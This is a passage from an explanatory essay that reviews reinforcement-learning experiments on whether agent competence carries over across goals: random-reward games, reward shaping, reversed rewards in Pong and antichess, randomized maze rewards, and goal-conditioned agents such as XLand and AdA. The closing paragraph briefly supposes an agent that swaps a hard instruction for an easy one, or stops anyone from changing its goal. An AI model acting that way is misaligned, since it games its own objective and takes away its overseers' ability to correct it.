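*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained a rule of the same kind on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from neural networks with random weights. Half of each reward depended on whether the agent chose the action that a random network selected, and half on another random network's score for the next state. These rewards correspond to no human purpose, yet they supplied useful experience. The trained rule outperformed its untrained version on all sixteen games, as well as on four more artificial games and six that people had designed.

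It remained worse than DQN on most of them, including all six human-designed games. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it averaged 47, compared with DQN's 188. Results also varied greatly between agents with the same rule and reward. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games, but the test put it at a disadvantage because it used much smaller networks and far less training than Oh and colleagues' own Atari evaluation.

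### A general algorithm, specialized agents

Each point on Bostrom's graph is an agent, so an algorithm that produces many agents is not a point on it. The DQN that plays Breakout has the same design as the one that plays Seaquest, but different weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well. Silver and colleagues likewise trained a separate AlphaZero for each board game, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for many domains to future work.

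This limits what the results can show about *goal-agnostic competence*, meaning skill that is equally available for any goal someone supplies, but it is not an objection to the training reading. In these experiments, the researchers never changed a skilled agent's goal and checked whether the skill survived, so the results bear on design-time orthogonality but not on run-time orthogonality.

### How people choose benchmark rewards

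DreamerV3's results on more than 150 tasks are much weaker evidence for the training reading than successes on as many randomly drawn goals would be. The total includes failures as well as some tasks counted twice. Two of the robot benchmarks share 20 tasks, and another benchmark repeats 26 of the Atari games with less training. Counting each task once leaves 147, and several of those differ only in the noise or scale of the reward.

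More importantly, people chose the tasks. Mnih and colleagues described the Atari games as "diverse and interesting", which is a sensible reason to study them, but games chosen this way are a poor sample of possible goals. A commercial game usually has to give beginners a few points early and more as they improve, which is close to the feedback a learning algorithm needs. Researchers also tend to keep the benchmarks on which methods can make progress, and they sometimes change a task until learning is feasible, as with Minecraft.

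Gaspard also filtered the random rewards, keeping a game only if two runs of Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, each learned within 65,536 steps to beat both the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions. DQN's success on those games is therefore unsurprising. Gaspard gives the number of games that passed but not the share of candidates that failed, which would be useful to know. That share would need careful interpretation, because a game could fail by being too easy, if repeating one action was already close to the best policy.

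*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) argues that the Atari games differ so much in appearance and mechanics that nobody could succeed on them through tuning alone, so good results must come largely from the learning algorithm. This convincingly answers the charge that researchers fitted their settings to particular games, but it doesn't address features that the rewards have in common.

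DreamerV3's discount factor, for example, is 0.997 on every task, so a reward 2,000 steps away is weighted at about a quarter of one percent of its full value. This may do little harm in a game that awards points every few seconds, but an agent whose only reward came at the end of a long project would have almost no incentive to begin. A developer could raise the discount factor for that goal, but that configuration was not tested on the 150 tasks.

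## Agents trained on inverted and randomized rewards

DreamerV3's benchmark tasks differ in their environments as well as their rewards. Other researchers have kept one environment and changed only the rewards, either by reversing a reward's sign or by assigning rewards at random. The results need careful interpretation because changing the reward doesn't always change the goal, and a reversed goal can be far easier to achieve than the original.

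A row of five cells is enough to show both problems. An agent starts in cell 3 and can step left, step right or stay. It receives a reward of −0.1 at every time step, including when it stays. Entering cell 5 adds a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to move straight to cell 5, for a return of −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 1), or 0.71. Standing still forever gives a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9), or −1.

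### When two rewards are the same goal

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the policy that was best before is still best. Any other positive multiplier has the same effect.

Engineers also add *shaping* rewards, extra payments for progress that give a learner some feedback before it reaches the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The engineer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s'*:

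$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The short proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds up the extra payments over a run of *T* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it doesn't control where it starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

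Suppose cells 1 to 5 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns an extra reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step into cell 5 earns an extra 1. After discounting, these extra rewards total 2. Standing still in cell 3 earns an extra 0.2 per step, which also totals 2 after discounting over an endless run. Walking to cell 5 now returns 2.71 and standing still returns 1, so walking is better by 1.71, the same margin as before. But the agent's first step to the right now earns a reward of 1 instead of −0.1, which makes the right policy much easier to discover. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can earn positive extra rewards under this scheme, but no policy can raise its total return by repeating the loop.

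*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if a run can end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change the goal in a task that can end. In the five cells, adding 0.3 to the reward for every step makes standing still worth 2 and walking to cell 5 worth only 1.28.

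Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from positive scaling and added constants, potential-based shaping is the only reward change depending solely on the transition that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. Researchers can still misjudge whether a particular change qualifies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could alter the optimal policy.

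An experiment with sixty reward functions may cover far fewer than sixty goals. If the functions differ only by scaling and shaping, they all represent the same goal, and success on all sixty shows only that agents can learn that one goal.

### A fair score for different rewards

Returns on two different rewards are not in the same units, so comparing them directly can mislead. A fairer score places an agent's return between a random policy's return and the best achievable return on the same reward:

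$$F_r(\pi)=\frac{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\text{random})}{\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\text{random})}$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π on reward *r*. A random policy scores 0, an optimal policy scores 1, and an agent that does worse than random scores below 0. Scaling the reward doesn't change the score. Neither does shaping, because it lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting state, which is a lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Nobody knows the best achievable return on most large tasks, so researchers often use a human's score instead, as in the Atari results, or design the task so that they know the maximum.

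In the five cells, a policy that picks each of its three actions equally often gets about −0.29, assuming a step left from cell 1 leaves the agent there. Walking to cell 5 gets 0.71, a fair score of 1, and standing still gets −1, a fair score of −0.71.

Flipping every sign gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step and −1 for entering cell 5. The best return rises from 0.71 to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and the agent gets it by never entering cell 5. The random policy's return also rises, to 0.29. An optimal agent has a fair score of 1 on both rewards, so the higher raw return doesn't show that agents are better at the reversed goal.

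Even equal fair scores would hide the most important difference, which is that flipping the signs turns a route-finding task into one that an agent can solve by standing still. If a policy always takes the same action in a given cell, there are 81 ways to choose the actions for cells 1 to 4. Only 9 of these policies take the agent from cell 3 to cell 5, and those are the optimal policies for the original reward. The other 72 are all optimal for the reversed one. Moving the reward from cell 5 to cell 1 would have been a much better test, because the best return would still be 0.71 and 9 of the 81 policies would still achieve it.

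The best policy for a reversed reward is the worst policy for the original, and in most tasks it takes little skill to do as badly as possible. An agent could get the lowest score in Breakout by never launching the ball. Success on a reversed reward is therefore little evidence of whether competence carries over to other goals, unless failing at the original task is difficult. Reversals can still matter for safety, since a sign error has produced a badly behaved language model. Agents that learn only from recorded behaviour can also respond quite differently to a reversed reward.

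### Games that stay difficult in reverse

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate DQN to control each paddle. A player always lost 1 for letting the ball past. The researchers varied the payoff for getting it past the opponent, from +1, as in ordinary Pong, down to −1, which penalized both players equally whenever the ball went out. After about 12.5 million training steps, the agents behaved very differently under different payoffs:

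| Payoff for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The same learning algorithm produced agents that competed when the payoff was +1 and cooperated when it was −1. The competing agents hit angled shots off the walls. The cooperating agents sometimes both moved to the top edge of the screen, where a random move can push a paddle in only one direction, and passed the ball horizontally. This let them keep it in play for a very long time.

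This version of Pong stays demanding because it reverses only part of the reward. If the researchers had flipped both payoffs, a player would have earned 1 for missing the ball, which takes no practice because agents that play at random almost never hit it. Tampuu and colleagues also considered rewarding both players whenever the ball went out, the exact reverse of their cooperative reward, but left this out because they did not expect interesting behaviour. That was sensible in a study of cooperation, but it means the researchers chose rewards they expected to produce interesting behaviour, even in an experiment designed to vary rewards.

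When the payoff for scoring was 0 or less, the agents also learned to stand still rather than serve, because play could never earn them anything. The game usually restarted because each agent took a small share of its actions at random, and one of these eventually launched the ball. Without these random actions, the agents could have avoided every penalty by never starting a game, and they might never have learned to rally.

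Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the study, that for any scoring payoff between −1 and 0, the best strategy once the ball is in play is still to keep it there forever. But if an agent expects to lose the rally, it can do better by scoring and taking the smaller penalty. Agents trained with a payoff of −0.5 averaged only about six hits per point, so cooperation can be the best strategy under a reward even when a learner is unlikely to find it.

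Neither version establishes that the agents were equally skilled at competing and cooperating, although the journal version adjusted the rewards to give each scheme an equally strong training signal. In ordinary Pong, two evenly matched players have an average return of zero, however good they are, so the researchers needed outside opponents to measure skill. In the journal version, the competitive agent beat a DQN trained against the game's built-in opponent 21 to 2 on average, but lost by 1.3 points to the best of four hand-written programs that followed the ball. The researchers did not run a comparable test for the cooperative agents.

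Chess also has a reversed form, called losing chess or antichess, in which players try to get rid of all their pieces. Losing ordinary chess on purpose is easy against an opponent who is trying to win, but difficult against one who is also trying to lose. Antichess therefore makes captures compulsory, since otherwise a player could refuse every piece on offer. Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess* notes that the game also drops castling, check and checkmate. These changes affect what players can do, so antichess is not a clean test of changing the reward alone.

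Antichess shows that a reversed goal can require very deep play. In *Losing Chess*, Mark Watkins announced a proof that White can always win after moving the king's pawn one square. A later blog post, *Antichess*, describes computations by which White wins in fewer than 80 moves against any defence. Both results come from exhaustive search rather than learning. Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues (2024) describe a learned player in *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, which combّines a self-trained neural network with a tree search, broadly as AlphaZero does for ordinary chess. A proper comparison of the two goals would require training a player for each with equal computing power and measuring how close each came to the best possible play.

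*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes AlphaZero models trained on nine altered versions of chess. Most of the versions change how the pieces move, but one changes only the payoff, counting stalemate as a win instead of a draw. A smaller share of games ended in draws under this rule than in classical chess. AlphaZero could learn the new objective, but this is so close to the original objective that the result is weak evidence about goals in general.

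### Randomized rewards in mazes

Reversing a reward still leaves a simple rule for the agent to learn. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues removed that rule and tested whether agents could learn anyway.

Their simplest maze was a room nine squares by nine, empty except for five objects. Two were worth 1 each and two were worth −1 each. The fifth, a key, was worth 0.1 and ended the run, so the best possible score was 2.1. An agent that failed to reach the key within 200 steps lost 1. Each level placed the agent and objects differently. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then tested them on new levels.

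In the randomized version, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*, separately for every object in every training level. Each level's rewards stayed fixed, so an agent that recognized the level could remember which objects to collect. They then rescaled the rewards so that the best achievable return was still 2.1 on every level, which deals with half of the fair-score problem. They did not change the rewards in the test levels.

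The table gives average scores for the three best agents in each condition. The agents used convolutional networks, a type of neural network common in image recognition. "Coin-toss rewards" means that *p* was 0.5.

| Training levels | Regular rewards: training levels | Regular rewards: new levels | Coin-toss rewards: training levels | Coin-toss rewards: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
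| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With regular rewards, training on more levels made the agents better on new levels without making them worse on the levels they had trained on. With coin-toss rewards, the agents learned up to 1,000 levels almost perfectly but scored only 1.2 out of 2.1 with 10,000. That is still far better than chance, because a random policy averages below zero in this maze. Measured from that baseline, the agents earned more than 57% of the available score.

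No agent could do well on new levels after coin-toss training, because nothing in the training levels indicated which objects would be valuable elsewhere. Partly randomized rewards are more informative. An object that normally pays *r* has an average payoff, before rescaling, of

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r$$

An agent that can't recognize individual levels can only respond to this average. When *p* is 0.2, the average is 0.6*r*, which defines the same goal as the regular reward because it is a positive rescaling of it. When *p* is 0.5, the average is zero and defines no goal. The agents trained on 10,000 levels followed this pattern. They learned the regular goal when *p* was 0.2, scoring 1.5 on new levels, but scored 0.5 when it was 0.4 and −0.1 when it was 0.5.

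### What the agents memorized

The agents' paths through randomized levels suggest that they learned to navigate instead of memorizing sequences of moves, which could also have produced high scores. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took an agent trained on 1,000 coin-toss levels and put it in one of those levels at an unfamiliar starting point. It went efficiently to the two objects that happened to be valuable there. In another test, the environment repeated the agent's previous move a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one, and the agent still found its way. The agent had, however, memorized which objects were valuable in each level.

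A different agent was trained on just 10 levels with regular rewards. When the researchers moved it to a new starting point in a familiar maze, it got trapped in a corner and bumped into walls until time ran out. It hadn't learned to navigate in general, though the agent trained on an arbitrary reward over many levels apparently had. The researchers selected these examples by hand and describe them as supplementary to their numerical results.

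The scores on new levels suggest that agents trained on more levels were much better at finding the key in unfamiliar rooms, even though their training rewards followed no pattern. The reward is 0.1 for reaching the key and −1 for running out of time. If an agent that can't tell which objects are valuable collects as many good ones as bad ones, an average score of −0.1 would mean that it ran out of time in about a fifth of new levels. An average of −0.6, the score after training on 10 coin-toss levels, would mean that it ran out of time in about two-thirds.

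This is modest evidence for the idea behind Silver and colleagues' pebble example, that earning many different rewards takes much the same abilities. Navigation was useful for every assignment of rewards, so the agent could improve at it on every level. Some researchers apply this idea by pretraining agents on random rewards.

### Randomized rewards in control tasks

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) ran a related test on simulated machines. Their tasks included Cartpole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it, and Thrower, in which a robot arm throws a ball into a box. They divided the range of one variable, such as the angle of the pole, into three equal bins. Each bin had a 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% chance of having its rewards multiplied by a random number between −1 and 1.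 The multipliers depended on the random seed that set the starting state, so an agent trained with one seed always faced the same altered reward, while an agent trained with 100 seeds faced 100 different ones. The researchers then evaluated the agents on the original reward.

Agents trained with a single seed learned the altered reward. With 100 seeds, they could not memorize all the alterations and mostly learned the original task instead. As in the mazes, the average reward explains why. A random multiplier between −1 and 1 averages zero, so if a share *p* of the bins have one, the average reward over many seeds is 1 − *p* times the original. That is half the original reward when half the bins are random, and zero when all of them are. Amy Zhang and colleagues report that performance collapsed when all the bins were random.

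Their Cartpole results are harder to interpret. The ordinary game gives a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, so any altered reward that favors keeping the game going also trains the agent to balance the pole, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. They also report in an appendix that agents performed quite well on Cartpole even with a random multiplier in every bin, which fits poorly with the collapse described in the main text. Thrower is the better test, but the researchers warn that its raw training rewards are not comparable across conditions, because changing the share of randomized bins also changes the average reward of a random policy. A fair score would correct for that change in the average.

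They also built a task in which an agent uncovers parts of a hidden picture of a handwritten digit and earns a reward for naming the digit correctly. When they randomized the right answers, agents could still learn all 10,000 training images perfectly, but only with a larger network.

### Why patternless rewards resist learning

In the regular mazes, an agent only needs to learn the signs of four objects to know what is valuable in every level. With coin-toss rewards, it needs to remember up to four signs for each level, or up to 40,000 for 10,000 levels. Learning one sign doesn't help with the others, so the amount to learn grows in proportion to the number of levels. More memory helps, as larger convolutional networks scored 1.6 in training on 10,000 coin-toss levels, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary ones.

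The learning algorithm can be used with any reward, but the design of the network also makes some patterns of reward easier to learn than others. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it tends to treat a diamond in one corner like a diamond in any other. This suits the regular mazes, where an object's value does not depend on its position. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues compared these networks with fully connected ones, which have no such built-in preference. After training on 1,000 regular levels, the convolutional agents scored 2.0 on new levels and the fully connected agents scored 1.6. On 10,000 coin-toss levels, where this preference did not help, the fully connected agents scored slightly higher in training, 1.3 against 1.2.

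Both reinforcement learning studies date from 2018 and used small networks, so their numbers are a poor guide to how much a modern network could memorize. With more capacity, an agent could learn more coin-toss levels, but the rewards would still have no pattern. Related work has continued on networks trained with labelled examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by adding outputs trained to predict random labels, and reports that memorization can either help or harm performance on new examples.

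Whether the maze results are evidence against the training reading depends largely on whether a patternless reward counts as a goal. Nearly all possible assignments of rewards to a large world are patternless, so the results are evidence against the reading if "almost any goal" means "almost any assignment of rewards". As the number of levels grows, a coin-toss reward should need more and more training relative to the regular reward, which gets no more complicated. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can fairly reply that they never meant to include such goals, since Bostrom and Armstrong both make exceptions for some very complicated ones. Strange goals like making paperclips or counting sand still follow a rule that applies everywhere.

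Gaspard's artificial games suggest that an agent's ability to learn from a reward depends more on whether the reward follows a pattern than on whether it serves a purpose, though Gaspard kept only games that an agent could learn. The same random networks scored every state in a game, so an agent could apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

The maze agents also had to remember what each object was worth in each level, because the image didn't show it. An engineer could have removed this difficulty by marking each object with a visible plus or minus sign. The single rule of collecting objects marked with a plus would then have worked in all 10,000 levels and any new ones.

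## Single policies that take the goal as an input

Visible plus and minus signs would have put the maze agent's goal into its input. To make one network serve many goals, engineers likewise add a description of the goal to its input and train it on a range of goals. After training, they can give the agent a different goal by changing that description, without changing the weights.

Researchers write such a *goal-conditioned policy* as π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*. The value functions take the goal as an input too, and become V(s,g) and Q(s,a,g). Training aims for a high return on average over the goals:

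$$J(\pi)=\sum_{g} p(g)\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \pi, g\right]$$

Here $G_0$ is the return from the start of a run, computed with $r_g$, the reward for goal *g*. The designers choose $r_g$ and $p(g)$, which sets how often each goal comes up.

For one goal in the seven-square corridor, a table of Q-learning estimates has 14 entries, one for each of the two actions in each square. If any square can be the goal, the table needs 98. A neural network doesn't have to learn all 98 separately, because the route to square 7 is mostly the same as the route to square 6. Universal value function approximators, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2015, were an early attempt to exploit this overlap with neural networks.

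### Turning failures into successes

An agent that gets a reward only at its goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, gets round this by changing the goal after the attempt. In the corridor, it works like this:

1. The agent starts in square 4 with the goal of reaching square 7.
2. It steps left twice, and time runs out in square 2.
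3. The algorithm stores both steps with the original goal. Neither earned a reward.
4. It then stores the same two steps again as an attempt to reach square 2. The second step now has a reward of 1.
5. The learning rule trains on both versions. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for stepping left from square 3 *when the goal is square 2* rises from 0 to 0.5.

The agent has learned nothing yet about reaching square 7, but it has begun to learn how to reach a square it is given as a goal. The relabelled record is accurate because the corridor works the same way whatever the agent was trying to do. It can be misleading when outcomes depend partly on chance, since a relabelled success may be due more to luck than to the action.

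Relabelling also requires a rule that can check whether any recorded state meets any goal. This is easy when goals are places, but it would be much harder for a goal like running a hospital well, because someone would have to work out what each failed attempt had achieved instead.

### Learning which states lead to which

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues described in 2022, builds relabelling into the learning rule and does without a separate reward signal. It relies on a definition of value as a probability:

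$$Q(s,a,g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = g \mid s_0=s,\, a_0=a)$$

Q is the chance of finding the agent at the goal if it is stopped at a random future moment, with later moments less likely. For example, an agent in square 4 is trying to reach square 7 and will stay there once it arrives. With γ = 0.9, stepping right first gives a value of 0.9³, or 0.73. Stepping left first delays its arrival by two steps and gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

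The algorithm learns to rank actions in this way by playing a matching game. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s,a), and another turns a goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). A pair gets a high score, *f*, when the two lists are close together. For each state and action in its records, the algorithm takes one state that the agent reached later in the same run and mixes it with states from other runs. It then trains the networks to pick out the true one by reducing

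$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g_{\text{true}})}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

To do well, the networks have to learn which actions tend to lead to which states. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has received.

### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The agents learned to control simulated robots without demonstrations. The table shows the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that an agent spent near its goal.

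| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Robot arm, hard bin-picking | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 |
| Four-legged robot, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a maze wall. In one maze, the four-layer network seemed to measure progress by straight-line distance, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network had learned the route around it.

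Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could reach goals farther away than any it had practised. They trained a four-legged robot only on goals up to 3 units from its starting point, then tested it in a U-shaped maze. The four-layer agent reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away. The 64-layer agent sometimes reached the most distant one, apparently by combining short trips it had already learned.

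These results show that an agent's failure doesn't prove its algorithm can't learn the task. A researcher with a four-layer network might have concluded that the humanoid couldn't learn to reach goals in the big maze, when the same algorithm could make some progress with a deeper network. But three standard algorithms gained nothing beyond four layers, and one of them, soft actor-critic, still did at least as well as the deep contrastive agents in the two humanoid mazes. Adding depth also raised the training time for the basic humanoid task from about 1.5 hours to 11.

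### OGBench and the work that followed

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for goal-conditioned agents of this kind, with 85 datasets covering mazes, robot arms and drawing. Each goal is a complete state of the simulation, and the agent should be able to reach any state from any other. In the largest button puzzle, the lights alone have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible arrangements.

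Park and colleagues tested six algorithms on five goals per task. The table gives success rates for three of them: contrastive learning, a hierarchical method that sets intermediate goals, and a goal-conditioned method related to Q-learning.

| Task | Contrastive | Hierarchical | Q-learning type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 95% | 96% | 71% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16% | 65% | 0% |
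| Same maze, records of short trips only | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 3% | 12% | 95% |
| Arranging four cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These scores date from launch, so they don't show what the best methods can do in 2026. They do show that an agent that can reach "any state" in principle may succeed very unevenly in practice, and that where it succeeds depends on the algorithm. A fourth algorithm, of a type that assumes actions have predictable results, reached 68% of its goals with a simple moving point in the giant maze but only 4% in a smaller maze with random teleporters.

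The failures, like the successes on Atari, come from a selected sample. Park and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their tasks, aiming for at least one task of each type on which the best existing method succeeded 20–30% of the time. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but an average score on it is weak evidence of what share of all goals an agent could reach.

The benefits of greater depth did not carry over well to offline training. When Wang and colleagues tried deeper contrastive networks, performance fell sharply on two OGBench datasets and improved slightly on a third. An offline agent cannot use a better network to collect better data, as an agent that explores can.

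Several papers from 2026 follow up on the work on deep networks. *Three Steps at a Time* is about learning from sequences of actions, and *Survival Reinforcement Learning* is about making self-supervised training more scalable. Others include *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* and *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

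Researchers also use OGBench to train agents for one goal at a time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) fixes a goal and relabels the whole dataset with a reward for it. The benchmark then tests design-time orthogonality instead of run-time orthogonality. Comparing the two kinds of agent on the same goals, with the same data and computing power, would measure how much skill an agent loses by being redirectable.

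### XLand

DeepMind's XLand is the widest test so far of goal-conditioned agents trained from random initial weights, without human text or demonstrations. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a simulated 3D world of ramps, floors, players and movable objects. A program generates the goals from about 200 basic conditions, such as holding a purple sphere, seeing an opponent or having a black pyramid on the orange floor. It can negate these conditions, require several at once or offer alternatives. With up to three alternatives of three conditions each, it can produce more than 10¹⁸ goals.

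The agent receives its goal and a first-person view, but not its reward or the other players' goals. During training, it earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which its goal is satisfied. Each game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps.

The network keeps some of the agent's knowledge separate from its goal. One part summarizes what the agent has observed without receiving the goal, and another uses the goal to select what matters from that summary. In this respect the agent resembles a model-based one. When Stooke and colleagues substituted a simpler design, performance dropped by about 30%.

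Early in training, the agent earned rewards for satisfying a goal and then for making the same goal false again, over and over. This avoids reversed goals that the agent could satisfy by standing still. For example, an agent whose goal is *not* to hold a sphere has nothing to do if it starts with empty hands, but has to act if it has just picked one up.

Stooke and colleagues also continuously filtered out training tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that point. Removing this filter in later training cut performance by about 65%. Without the filter or the alternating goals, an agent starting from scratch learned nothing useful. The final agent could accept a very wide range of goals only because its designers had controlled which ones it practised.

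### Goals the XLand agent could and couldn't reach

The agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 tasks that had been kept out of training. This is an easy standard to meet, because one successful time step out of 900 is enough. On the median task, the agent scored 112% of a benchmark set by the best mixture of earlier agents. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how close the agent came to the best possible play.

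Nearly all of the complete failures involved making another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues judged that a person couldn't do these tasks either, and reported success on every other task. It is fair to excuse failure at impossible goals, but one of their hand-designed tasks suggests that the agent also had trouble with achievable ones. The other player followed the agent around, so the agent could have led it to the right floor, but it failed to do so. It did learn an easier version of the task after 30 minutes of further training.

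Other failures had more to do with the world than the goal. In one task, the agent had to get near an object across a chasm, but it fell in and was trapped. "Be near this object" is an ordinary XLand goal, but the training worlds had no inescapable pits. The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb from floor to floor, though it built one in a simpler task.

Stooke and colleagues ran the most direct test of run-time orthogonality by changing an agent's goal in the middle of a game in 500 tasks. The agent's goal had never changed during a game in training. After the switch, it performed almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory was wiped at the moment of the change, so having pursued the old goal did not measurably hurt its performance on the new one. The test was easy, because each goal consisted of a single condition and the other players stood still, but the result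 is still good evidence that one trained network can use the same skills for different goals.

### AdA and unfamiliar rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The agent, AdA, often couldn't see the rules and had to discover them by experiment. Like the earlier agent, it received an encoded goal, but it also received its previous reward and could remember earlier attempts at the same task.

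AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks and was tested on 1,000 new ones. When it had more than one attempt, its score improved on more than 80% of them, with no change to its weights. On 30 more tasks that people had designed, it improved about as quickly as human players did. It solved some that the humans couldn't, probably because those tasks demanded precise control. It failed at others that the humans could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is very rare in XLand.

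This is impressive evidence of general skill, but more of it concerns new rules than new kinds of goal. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA, like the earlier agent, learned much better from tasks chosen to suit its current ability than from tasks sampled uniformly. They expected most randomly drawn tasks to be too hard or too easy for it to learn much from.

### What a goal input can express

The XLand test goals are a better sample than the Atari games for judging the training reading, because a program generated them and nobody removed the ones the agent failed to learn. Once the network is trained, giving it a new goal requires only a new input.

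These policies accept only the kinds of goal their designers chose in advance. Every XLand goal is a true-or-false statement about the world at one moment. That covers "the cube is on the red floor", but not "visit the red floor before the blue one" or "make as many paperclips as possible". OGBench goals are narrower in one way, because each is a single complete state. Someone who wants a robot to put a ball in a particular place also has to specify the position of the robot's legs. Other methods remove much of this restriction by accepting an arbitrary reward function as the input.

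Even among the goals that an input can express, a policy is better at some than others. The robot in the U-shaped maze could reach some places and not others, and XLand's agent was much worse at goals that depended on influencing another player. These agents are competent at a broad range of goals, but their competence is far from independent of the goal.

### Many goals or one

One reasonable view is that such an agent has whatever goal is in its input. If the input changes from "hold the purple sphere" to "stand on the red floor", the agent's goal changes while its abilities stay the same, so one network occupies many points on Bostrom's graph at the same level of intelligence. This would be run-time orthogonality, at least for the goals the input can express.

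On the other view, the input is an instruction, and the agent's only stable disposition is to follow it. A taxi driver who takes one passenger to the airport and the next to the zoo hasn't had a change of values in between. The mathematics allows this description too. If we treat the goal as part of the state, all the separate rewards become one:

$$\tilde{s}=(s,g), \qquad \tilde{r}(\tilde{s},a)=r_g(s,a)$$

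A policy that takes the goal as an input is trained with a single reward function, which rewards it for doing what the input specifies. Researchers who test it on many goals are still testing one agent with one disposition.

The choice between these views matters less than it seems for what people could build. An engineer could permanently set the goal input to "hold the purple sphere", and the policy would then behave like an agent built only for that purpose. Armstrong's machine similarly gets its skill from the question-answerer inside it and its goal from another component.

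The two views might predict different behaviour if the agent could change its own input. An agent that wanted to satisfy whatever instruction it had might replace a difficult instruction with an easy one, whereas an agent that wanted the purple sphere itself would have a reason to leave the instruction alone and to stop anyone else from changing it. The XLand agent's goal comes from outside the simulated world, so the agent can neither change nor protect it, and its smooth switch from one goal to another is consistent with both views.

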